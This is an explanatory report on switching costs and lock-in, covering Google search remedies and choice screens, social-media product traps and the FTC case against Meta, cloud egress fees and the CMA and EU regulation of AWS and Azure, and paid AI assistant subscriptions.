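After the European Commission ruled against Google in 2018, Google began showing a choice screen on Android phones in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The first version, introduced in April 2019, appeared when someone opened Google's app store after an update. It offered five search apps and five browsers, and people could install as many as they liked alongside those already on the phone. Google later replaced it with a screen on which rival search engines had to pay for a place.

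Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, compared the European measures with those in Russia and Turkey. They estimate that Google's market share fell by less than 1 percentage point in the EEA and by more than 10 in both Russia and Turkey. Their earlier estimates, which they summarised on VoxEU, were 7 points for Russia and 12 for Turkey, also larger than the fall in Europe.

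The paper attributes the difference to the number of users each measure reached, local market conditions and the design of the remedies. Russia, like the EEA, used a choice screen, but Russians already knew Yandex, a popular local search engine. Many Europeans were choosing between Google and search engines they had never tried, so the small European effect is what the Bing experiment would predict. In Turkey, the competition authority focused on what Google could demand of phone makers, which affected the default itself. Because the three markets differed in several ways at once, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from Yandex and how much from the design of the screens.

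A choice screen could even help the leader. When Allcott and colleagues simulate an active choice on every browser, including Edge, Google's share rises from 88.9 to 89.1 percent because a few more people leave Bing than join it. *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* argues that choice screens make users better off at first but, in the longer term, deprive the weaker search engine of the use it needs to learn. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* questions whether regulators should eliminate defaults at all, since a small search engine that is the default for a limited group of users can improve and attract investment. Both arguments are theoretical and depend on how much a search engine learns from additional users.

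### How much Google's data is worth

When people search for a phrase and keep skipping the first result to click on the third, the search engine can move the third result up. This data feedback benefits everyone who later searches for the same phrase. It helps little with common searches, because every large search engine has already handled millions of searches for "facebook". It could help more with rare searches. On Bing, over twelve months in 2021 and 2022, more than 38 percent of searches were for phrases that people had entered fewer than 100 times.

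Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 phrases that had not appeared in Bing's records for a year, and measured how often people clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. They counted only the changes in clicking that came from Bing putting a different page at the top, because clicks also depend on what searchers want, which can change over time. For example, the first people to search for a news event may want to read about it, while later ones may only be checking the date, so clicks can fall even as the results get better.

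More data helped, but by less and less. Each doubling of the number of searches adds nearly the same amount to the click rate. In the fitted formula, going from one search to ten adds about 1.4 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.5 points added by going from 300 to 1,900.

The researchers estimate that if Bing had all of Google's data, the click rate on its top result would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, but Google's market share would stay at 88.9 percent. Better results would win Bing few users because most Google users would never see them.

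Users also seem to react weakly to differences in quality, even when they see them. The researchers secretly reversed the order of the results on each page for some of the people paid to use Bing. These people rated Bing lower than others did but were only slightly less likely to keep it. The reversal reduced Bing's share by an estimated 3.4 points, though the data were also consistent with no effect or a fall of 9 points. The reversed results were about as bad as Google users had originally expected Bing's to be. Mehta's 2024 ruling had cited similar evidence from Google's internal experiments, which suggested that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

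The data estimate is less certain than the rest of the study, as its authors acknowledge. It is based only on new phrases and covers click and query data, but not other advantages of size, such as a larger index of web pages. It also describes Bing, which already handles many searches. Because early data is the most useful, a new search engine would gain far more from Google's records than Bing would. That may be the better argument for sharing the data, though a new search engine would still have to get people to try it.

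### The 2025 remedies

Mehta announced his remedies on 2 September 2025. He barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini AI app, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors*. Google also may not tie phone makers' access to its app store, or their share of its revenue, to where they place its search products, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025). In a later ruling he limited default contracts to one year, PYMNTS reported.

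Google may still pay to be the default search engine. Mehta thought that banning these payments would hurt the companies receiving them more than it would help competition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, he reasoned that those companies would have to either keep Google as the default without being paid or accept less lucrative deals with other search engines. Small browser developers might not survive the loss of revenue, and phones might cost more. He also declined to require choice screens.

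The government also asked for Google to be made to sell Chrome and possibly Android. Mehta refused, saying the government had "overreached" because Google had not used either product to impose the illegal restraints (quoted in AEI's *Google avoids breakup but faces new data sharing requirements*). The 2024 ruling was mainly about distribution contracts, and a forced sale went beyond it. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, agrees with the refusal but finds inconsistencies in how the order ends the unlawful contracts.

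Google must give "qualified competitors" parts of its search index and some records of how users interact with results, but it can withhold its advertising data. Hughes Hubbard's *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v. Google search case* adds that Google must supply the shared data at marginal cost. Competitors can also buy Google's search results on ordinary commercial terms for five years while they build their own systems. According to FGS Global's *Antitrust Alert*, a technical committee will monitor compliance and the remedies last six years.

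Critics doubt that rivals will get enough data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that Mehta narrowed the government's data proposals so much that they may not work. It estimates that Google's index is at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's. Tech Policy Press' *US Court's remedies not enough given Google can continue to pay* uses an older British estimate, in which Bing's index is about a fifth the size of Google's, and suggests that a competitor might not need the whole index. Its greater concern is whether the user data will be useful and arrive in time.

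The Bing experiment partly supports Mehta's caution about banning payments. If a ban made Bing the default everywhere, many people would end up with a search engine they liked less. But the experiment also suggests that sharing data will achieve little by itself, because people change their minds about Bing by using it. One-year contracts give rivals a regular chance to bid to be the default and get people to try their search engines, but Google earns more from each default and can usually outbid them.

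The state governments in the case similarly argue on appeal that, unless the court bans the payments, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Antitrust enforcers want the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to uphold the monopoly finding and reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October that Google wants the court to throw out the finding and says it won by competing on the merits.

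Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the lower court over what the remedies require. Google says the enforcers want measures that go beyond Mehta's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

### Have AI assistants taken searches from Google?

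The Progressive Policy Institute notes that Mehta's remedies ruling opens with generative AI, which he expected to transform online search. That expectation was one reason for his restraint, since a court may need to intervene less in a market that new products are already changing.

There is little public evidence that AI assistants have reduced the use of search. During the remedies trial in May 2025, the Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the previous month for the first time, and he blamed AI. Google responded that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both statements could be true, because people can search through Google's own app instead of Safari. Both companies had an interest in the case. Apple wanted to keep its payments from Google, which were easier to defend if Google already faced strong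 competition.

Market share can't settle the question either, because StatCounter only compares search engines with one another. A question someone asks ChatGPT instead of Google isn't counted, so Google could keep 90 percent of a shrinking market. A better test would track the same people before and after they started using an assistant, much as the browser extension tracked people who tried Bing.

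Assistants have an advantage that Bing lacked. Few people have a reason to try a second search engine that does the same job as the first, but someone may open an assistant to write a letter or fix a spreadsheet, find that it also answers questions well, and begin searching less without changing a default. Google has responded by putting AI-written answers above its search results, so some people who want that kind of answer can get it without leaving Google.

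## Social networks: why people stay where others are

Social networks are harder to leave on one's own than search engines because much of their value comes from the other people on them. In the messaging example at the start, each user would need to be paid 18 to leave by herself but would pay up to 2 for everyone to leave together. Economists have asked students for both amounts for TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake.

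### Products that users wish did not exist

The users in the messaging example wanted a better service, but people may also want a product to disappear. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes a *product market trap*, in which active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist.

In a trap, each new user adds to the direct network effect and also makes things worse for people who stay out. A student might prefer that Instagram did not exist. When a few classmates join, she misses a few jokes and invitations. Once most of them have joined, she misses so much that she joins too, though she would still prefer that no one had it. The earliest users of a platform probably like it, since they faced little pressure to join, while later users are more likely to be trapped.

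Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, summarise their experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. Each student stated how much money she would need to deactivate an account for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it to her only if her answer implied she would accept. She could therefore miss a deal she wanted by overstating her price, or end up with one she didn't want by understating it.

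| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, after hearing that all other participants at her university will be asked to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| The student and all other participants at her university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These averages suggest that students lose a lot by being left out. Compared with using TikTok as usual, the average student is $55 worse off if she leaves alone and $24 better off if everyone leaves. Being off TikTok is worth $79 more to her when the others are off it too. For Instagram, the difference is $53. Many students who did not use the apps would also pay to have them switched off on campus, including 83 percent of those not on TikTok. Some of them may have been worse off because other students used TikTok, while others may just have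 disapproved of it.

The $39 in the table suggests that agreeing to leave together would not be enough. Even a student who expected others to leave wanted money to give up TikTok, perhaps because it would still show her videos from people outside her university. If a whole campus quit, many students would soon be tempted to go back, whereas in the messaging example nobody wants to return to the old service once everyone has moved.

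The evidence of a trap is weaker for Instagram than the average suggests, since only 46 percent of its users put a negative value on it, compared with 60 percent for TikTok. But when asked directly, 57 percent of Instagram users and only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform. A student might welcome a month without TikTok during term and still not want it gone for good. Among users who wanted a platform switched off, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok said they kept using it mainly for fear of missing out. College students use these apps heavily, so the amounts would probably differ for other people.

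### Leaving Facebook alone

The students were predicting how they would feel without the apps, but Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, measured what happened when people left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The 2,743 users first said how much they would need to be paid to leave. The researchers then randomly chose some of them to deactivate their accounts, and checked that they had done so.

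People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported feeling better. Afterwards they could return to the same friends, most of whom had never left. Yet several weeks later they were spending over a fifth less time in Facebook's mobile app than people who had stayed.

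The network had not changed, so a network effect cannot explain this drop in use. Part of people's earlier use probably came from habit or from overestimating how much they would miss. But they still valued Facebook, and the amount they would accept for deactivating it fell by only 14 percent, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*

The result also suggests that the students may have overestimated how much they would lose by leaving while others stayed. The Facebook users also left on their own, and on average they felt better. But they used a different app several years earlier, and a month without Facebook in 2018 may have hurt their social lives less than a month without Instagram would hurt a student's.

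### How networks lose their users

Large social networks have declined before. News Corporation bought Myspace, then the leading social network in the United States, for about $580 million in 2005. Facebook overtook it in American visitors in 2009, and News Corporation sold Myspace two years later for about $35 million. Facebook had opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread to other colleges before admitting the general public in 2006. A student mostly wanted to reach people at her own college, so Facebook could become useful to her while it was still tiny nationally, without having to attract all of Myspace's users at once. Myspace's cluttered pages and heavy advertising gave people other reasons to leave.

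TikTok depended even less on its users' friends. People spend more than 70 percent of their time on TikTok in a feed that chooses videos by predicting what each person will want to watch next. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly American users by the start of 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. People could watch TikTok without closing their Facebook accounts. In 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook, estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok were spending 17 to 26 percent less time on Facebook because of it.

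Facebook's network had also lost some value. People had kept adding friends for over a decade and rarely removed them, so their feeds filled with former classmates and people they had met once. They increasingly shared news in private group chats instead of posting publicly. A large network of old contacts may be less useful than a small one of current friends, even though nobody has left.

Moving to a service that works much like the old one is harder. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, many users tried Mastodon, a similar service that runs on many independently operated servers. In *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023), Jiahui He and colleagues tracked 136,009 people who moved. On average, only about 6 percent of the accounts each person followed on Twitter had moved too. Many people kept using both services, so they didn't have to choose, but this also gave their friends less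 reason to move. The Guardian reported that Mastodon's active users fell from over 2.5 million in early December 2022 to about 1.8 million in the first week of January.

Bluesky, another service similar to Twitter, did better among academics. Quelle, Denker and colleagues studied 300,000 of them in *Why Academics Are Leaving Twitter for Bluesky* (2025) and found that 18 percent had moved between 2023 and early 2025. Academics were much more likely to move after the people they read had moved than after their own readers had. This fits the common experience of reading more than posting. It also means a few widely read people can draw many others after them. Academics who rebuilt more of their old network on Bluesky stayed more active there, but this may be because enthusiasts put more effort into finding their old contacts.

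Eighteen percent is a large share for a group with no central organisation, but more than four-fifths had still not moved. Academics also have unusually clear communities, with shared conferences and journals, so they may find it easier to move together than Twitter users in general do.

### The case against Meta

TikTok's rise helped Meta win a major antitrust case. At the end of 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency, accused Meta of protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC said Meta dominated "personal social networking" and that its only competitors there were Snapchat and a small service called MeWe. Judge James Boasberg rejected this market definition in November 2025 and found that TikTok and YouTube competed in the same market as Meta.

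Boasberg relied on several kinds of evidence about where people turn when they use Meta's apps less. He gave most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List tracked 6,000 people's phone use and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They cut their time on the app by about two-thirds. List then divided each app's share of the freed time by its usual share of the person's phone time. If YouTube normally took 10 percent of someone's phone time but received 20 percent of the freed time, its ratio would be 2.

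| App that gained time | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

TikTok and YouTube scored higher than Snapchat, which the FTC itself counted as a competitor. Bans and outages also suggested that people use Instagram as a substitute for TikTok. Nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians were spending 150 percent more time on Instagram, compared with a rise of about 25 percent in a weighted average of similar countries. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, time on Instagram rose by 58 or 72 percent, depending on the measure.

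With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30 percent of the time people spent in this market. Without YouTube, its share was 54 percent and falling, by the estimate of the FTC's own expert. Boasberg considered even that too low for a monopoly. He also held that the law required the FTC to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly. He did not decide whether Meta had one when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp, or when the FTC sued.

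The ruling does not show that people can easily leave Facebook. Someone paid to spend less time there can watch YouTube instead and still open Facebook to see her cousin's wedding photos. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recognised that people rarely replace one free app entirely with another, and it measured competition mainly by time. Only 17 percent of the time Americans spend on Facebook, and 7 percent of the time they spend on Instagram, now goes to content from friends. But a few minutes with friends' posts may be the reason someone keeps her account. The students' fear of missing out on Instagram suggests that time spent is a poor measure of what keeps people on a platform.

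There is better evidence that friends' posts do little to keep people scrolling. When Facebook showed some users 20 percent more content from friends and others 20 percent less, the time either group spent barely changed. When Instagram introduced Reels, its short videos from strangers, it withheld them from a control group. People who had Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on the app than those who didn't.

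Economists who want the ruling reversed object to using present behaviour to judge past power. In the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026), they point out that a monopolist raises its price until any further increase would drive away too many customers. At that price, customers are ready to switch even to poor substitutes, which a court may mistake for real competition. Economists call this the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about packaging. For a free app, the equivalent of a price increase is lower quality or more advertising.

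When Facebook removed all advertisements for a small group of users, they spent 7 percent more time on it. Boasberg took this as a sign that users hardly mind the advertisements. The economists answer that a company that would gain so little extra use by removing advertisements can profitably keep them, as a monopolist would. The experiment fits both readings. The economists' objection is strongest for the years before TikTok arrived, when users who wanted their friends' news had fewer places to go. It is weaker against the evidence that TikTok took so much time from Facebook and Instagram.

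The FTC is appealing to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) quoted an FTC spokesperson as saying Meta's market power had been on full display in 2020. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, reported that the agency argued Judge Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued. In its reply, Meta stressed how little of its feeds now comes from friends, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The court had not scheduled oral argument when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta on 27 August. In October the FTC was still urging the judges to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

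### Connecting WhatsApp to its rivals

The European Union has tried to weaken the network effect. Its Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to exchange messages with smaller ones that ask to connect, so that someone could leave WhatsApp and still write to her friends there. The duty has applied to WhatsApp since March 2024, starting with messages between two people, including pictures, voice messages, videos and files. Group chats come next, and voice and video calls follow by 2027. The services must also preserve end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone except the sender and the recipient from reading a message.

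In November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to chat with people on two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, which are much better known for privacy, had declined to connect because they did not want to weaken their protections. The arrangement therefore left out the services most likely to attract dissatisfied WhatsApp users.

WhatsApp users also have to switch the feature on, so a person who moves to BirdyChat can reach only the WhatsApp contacts who have done so. In the messaging example, more than 90 percent of users would have to switch it on before moving alone became worthwhile. The default effect could therefore keep the network effect in place even after the law has removed the technical barrier.

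By the end of 2025, WhatsApp's connection to other messaging apps was too new, and the partner apps too small, to show whether interoperability makes people more willing to leave WhatsApp. Even low use would be hard to interpret, because people might be content with WhatsApp or might already keep Signal on the same phone for the few friends who prefer it. The interoperability duty covers messages between people, while Meta's separate business terms govern chatbots on WhatsApp.

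### When other users matter

A direct network effect can keep people using a product only if they value other users being there. Bursztyn and colleagues included a maps app in their experiment for comparison, and only 5 percent of students said they would prefer a world without it. A maps app may improve as more people use it, but a student who doesn't use one isn't left out by friends who do. A person who asks an AI assistant to explain a tax form also gets the same explanation whether or not her friends use that assistant. Other users would matter more if her colleagues kept their shared projects in the assistant, because leaving would then cut her off from their work.

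## Cloud services: the cost of moving a running business

A firm can leave its cloud provider without persuading other firms to leave too. It rents computers, storage and ready-made software over the internet, and the service works much the same however many other firms use it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, and Microsoft began selling its rival service, Azure, in 2010. Customers liked paying by the hour instead of buying machines that might sit idle.

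Less than 1 percent of cloud customers change provider each year, according to *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the final decision of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA lists the factors that keep customers from switching but does not rank them.

### What holds a firm in place

For a firm with a lot of custom software, the software itself is probably the biggest obstacle to switching providers. Each provider offers services that nobody else sells, such as DynamoDB, a database that only AWS runs. Programs store and fetch records in it using DynamoDB's own commands, so a firm that moves to Azure has to rewrite those commands, convert the records and test that nothing has broken. A firm that uses PostgreSQL, an open-source database that every large provider offers, can mostly copy its database across. But it still has to redo its access rules, which determine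 who may read which data, because each provider has its own system for them. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, warned investors in 2017 that some of the Google cloud services it relied on had no alternative on the market.

Staff skills also make it harder to move. An engineer who has spent five years on AWS knows its tools, its billing and how it tends to fail. She would have to relearn much of this on Azure. Her employer probably hired her colleagues for their knowledge of AWS too.

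Large customers often sign committed-spend contracts as well. A firm might promise to spend $10 million over three years in return for a discount. If it moves a fifth of its work elsewhere after the first year, it may still owe the full $10 million, so moving saves it nothing until the contract ends. The CMA found that rivals can profitably compete against these deals, and that the deals therefore do not harm competition in their current form. They can still delay a firm's departure by a year or two. AI companies offer large customers similar contracts.

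Software licences mainly tie firms to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Many firms run Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server in the cloud. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for this software than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers, and that customers usually cannot take licences they already own to AWS or Google. Dependence on the programs that kept offices on Windows can therefore also influence which cloud they choose.

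Finally, providers charge *egress fees* for moving data out of their cloud. Regulators have given these fees a lot of attention, and the CMA calls them a key commercial barrier. But for most firms with complicated software, they are probably the weakest barrier to switching.

### The bill for 500 terabytes

AWS charges for data sent out over the internet from its US data centres, at rates that depend on the monthly volume. At standard prices, a customer sending 500 terabytes in one month would pay about $29,000.

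| Data sent in the month | Price per gigabyte | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 gigabytes | Free | $0 |
| Rest of the first 10 terabytes | $0.09 | $891 |
| Next 40 terabytes | $0.085 | $3,400 |
| Next 100 terabytes | $0.07 | $7,000 |
| Last 350 terabytes | $0.05 | $17,500 |
| Total | | $28,791 |

Suppose the firm has 30 applications and a cloud bill of $100,000 a month. Ten applications use only basic rented machines and take two engineer-weeks each to move. Fifteen use the provider's databases and take six engineer-weeks each. Five depend heavily on proprietary services and take 26 engineer-weeks each. The total is 240 engineer-weeks, or $960,000 at $4,000 a week. Running both versions for six months adds another $300,000 if it duplicates half the cloud bill. These figures are invented, but the egress fee would matter much only if they were far too high. Even if the engineering cost a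 quarter as much, the fee would be only 12 percent of it.

The $1.26 million total is also a reason a firm may ignore a cheaper rival. Switching to a provider that charged 15 percent less would save it $180,000 a year, so the move would take seven years to pay for itself. Abolishing the egress fee would shorten that period by about two months.

The fee matters more to a firm with a lot of data and little software, such as a film archive. It also matters more to a firm that uses two clouds side by side (multihoming), because that firm pays it repeatedly. Sending 50 terabytes a month from AWS to another provider would cost more than $51,000 a year at these prices.

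AI may reduce the larger cost. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the CMA expects AI coding agents to cut the engineering effort of switching "at least to a degree". If they cut it by three-quarters in the example, the move would pay for itself in three years instead of seven. The firm would still have to test the new system and run it alongside the old one. So far, though, the cloud providers have built migration agents mainly to help firms move from their own machines into the cloud.

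### What the British investigation found

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020. The CMA estimated market shares for the UK and the European Economic Area together.

| Provider | Share of raw computing and storage, 2024 | Share of tools for building and running applications, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
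| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

The CMA also found that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital. Amazon's accounts show that AWS made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on worldwide sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, a margin of 37 percent. The comparison with the cost of capital is better evidence, because a margin can mislead in a business that needs so many expensive data centres. The CMA calculated that prices 5 percent above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year. It did not find that prices actually were 5 percent too high, and some had fallen while others had risen.

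A switching rate below 1 percent would also be normal in a market full of satisfied customers. Many customers told the CMA that the costs of moving or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits, which is stronger evidence of lock-in. But switching costs cannot fully explain the position of AWS and Microsoft. The CMA's data on new customers, who have nothing to move, also pointed to the two companies staying ahead. New customers may choose them for their wide range of services, or because smaller providers have higher average costs. The large providers also give some start-ups free credits, much like the low opening prices in Klemperer's model, although the CMA did not think these credits were harming competition yet.

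ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report* describes how both companies rejected the findings. Amazon's *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness*, written to oppose similar EU plans, cites a Deloitte figure that more than 70 percent of European customers use several cloud providers. The CMA found that this is uncommon among small and medium-sized customers, and that large ones still spend most of their cloud budget with one provider. The two findings are partly compatible, because a firm that runs one analysis tool on Google Cloud and everything else on AWS uses two providers but would still find AWS very hard to leave.

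The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided instead to investigate Microsoft's business software and keep negotiating with both companies over the cloud. The CMA said Microsoft had made no material progress on licensing, while both companies had offered changes on egress fees and interoperability. Under these offers, British customers would get 180 days to move their data out free of charge, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS, even if they moved only one service. The companies would also charge no more than cost for data sent between clouds in regular use, and would connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

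Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* calls these commitments non-binding. Mark Boost, who runs the British provider Civo, doubted that voluntary arrangements would have a real impact, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. But the companies agreed to write the egress terms into customers' contracts, so a customer could enforce those terms even if the regulator could not.

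The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) reports that the CMA then proposed, in October, to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and said that AWS and Microsoft could do more to improve choice in the cloud. In November the CMA began asking developers how they use access-management systems and Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications that works on all the large clouds. Those questions concern the work of rebuilding software, which accounts for most of the cost in the example.

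### What the EU Data Act changes

The European Union's Data Act has regulated switching between cloud services since 12 September 2025. A provider may require no more than two months' notice from a departing customer, and then normally has 30 days to complete the switch. If the provider can show that this is technically unfeasible, it may take up to seven months. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve data.

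Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge departing customers no more than the provider's own costs of making the switch. From that date they may not charge for switching, though they may still recover their costs when a customer regularly sends data between two clouds. Penalties for ending a contract early do not count as switching charges, so the ban has little effect on committed-spend contracts.

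The technical rules depend on the service. A provider of raw computing must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new supplier. Providers of databases and other more elaborate services need only offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. They do not have to develop new technology or hand over their own. A firm can therefore take its records out of DynamoDB, but it still has to rewrite the programs that used them. In the 500-terabyte example, the January 2027 rule removes the $28,791 but leaves most of the $1.26 million.

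Amazon points out that in 2024 it waived data transfer (egress) fees for customers leaving AWS entirely. If egress fees had been the main barrier to switching, noticeably more customers should switch after such changes. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority wrote that the effect of the fee changes on customers' choice remained to be seen.

### The gatekeeper decisions

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the law that required WhatsApp to connect to its rivals. The usual test for an important gateway is 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that people who use a cloud through their employer's contract are hard to count. Neither service met the thresholds, so the Commission relied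 on a broader assessment that included size, lock-in and switching costs.

*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the European Commission's reasons for the designation. AWS and Azure are the largest providers in the EU, and many businesses use them to deliver services to consumers. The Commission found that their size and range create strong dependence, and that proprietary technical features in particular make switching difficult. This supports treating software as a bigger barrier to switching than egress fees, though the Commission did not publish a measure of either. It also wrote that both companies had led the market for nearly two decades, which fits AWS better than Azure.

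The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), published in June, described the companies' AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of provider. Demand for AI had grown quickly in between, but the regulators may also have weighed similar evidence differently.

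The companies have until June 2027 to comply. Kirkwood expects the rules to require continuous data portability and to let customers switch between software services offered through a cloud. Few of the law's other obligations were designed for the cloud, and a third investigation is still examining whether the law suits cloud services. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said interoperability requirements might follow. Such requirements could address proprietary features better than a right to export data would.

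Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). It mainly objects that a cloud is not a gateway. An online shop may run on AWS, but AWS does not decide which shops consumers see, whereas a search engine can. Many firms also use the cloud only for internal work such as accounting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the same objection in *EU's Cloud "Gatekeeper" Designation Is Another Overreach Under the DMA* (2026), and argues that the EU should use ordinary antitrust law against any proven harm. The gateway objection is a reasonable argument about the scope of the law, but firms could be locked in whether or not a cloud counts as a gateway.

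Microsoft complained that the Commission had ignored Google Cloud, which has about 14 percent of the world market, compared with Azure's 21 percent. Google's customers face the same kinds of switching costs, as Snap's warning shows. But gatekeeper rules are meant for companies with an entrenched market position, and Google's position is weaker than Microsoft's.

### Firms that have left

37signals, a small American software company that sells the project-management service Basecamp and the email service HEY, left the cloud and published the figures. It spent $3.2 million on the cloud in 2022. In October of that year, David Heinemeier Hansson, its co-owner and chief technology officer, announced that it would go back to running its own machines. The company bought about $700,000 worth of servers and had moved its applications by the following summer. By 2024, Hansson said the company was saving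 almost $2 million a year, with no increase in staff.

The company's stored files took longer to move because its four-year contract with AWS ran until the summer of 2025. It then replaced that service, which cost nearly $1.5 million a year, with about $1.5 million of storage equipment. AWS waived roughly $250,000 in egress fees, about two months of the old storage bill. Hansson expected to save more than $10 million in total over five years. These are his own calculations, and they leave out what his engineers could have built instead of moving systems.

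Dropbox made a similar but larger move, shifting most of its users' files from AWS to its own data centres, and reported savings of about $75 million over 2016 and 2017.

37signals no longer rents servers or file storage from a public cloud, so it overcame technology dependence as well as provider dependence. Dropbox did so only partly, because it kept some users' files on AWS. Both companies had unusual advantages. 37signals had run its own servers before and still had data-centre space and experienced staff. Demand for its products was steady, so it could buy the right number of machines. Dropbox stored enough data to justify designing its own storage system. Other firms with large, predictable bills, portable software and experienced engineers could probably copy them. A start-up with unpredictable traffic would struggle to, as would a retailer that relies on several proprietary systems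 and has no staff who have run servers. Both companies also chose when to leave, a choice government users lacked when the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

### Lock-in without a network effect

Cloud services have modest network effects, since a popular cloud attracts more trained engineers and more compatible software, though Amazon argues that they have none. But a firm could be locked in to AWS even if it were the only customer. In the 500-terabyte example, each new application that uses the provider's database adds six engineer-weeks, or $24,000, to the cost of leaving, and each one built around proprietary services adds $104,000. Developers usually choose those services to finish sooner, and the firm finds out what the choice cost only if it tries to leave.

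## Chat assistants: how readily paying users switch

A subscriber to a chat assistant has much less to move than a cloud customer. She can ask a rival assistant the same question in the same words and cancel her old subscription that evening. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used the card payments of 174 million American consumers to measure how often people switch.

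### What the card records show

The records come from the payments company Fiserv and cover 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. The researchers identified payments to OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini and xAI for Grok. To be fairly sure of seeing each person's main card, they limited their main analysis to months with at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million people (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). One of the four researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, but Fiserv has no obvious stake in which assistant people choose.

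In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers paid for at least one of the four services, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less. Of all consumers, 2.4 percent paid OpenAI and 0.5 percent paid Anthropic. PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) estimates that 4.5 percent pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

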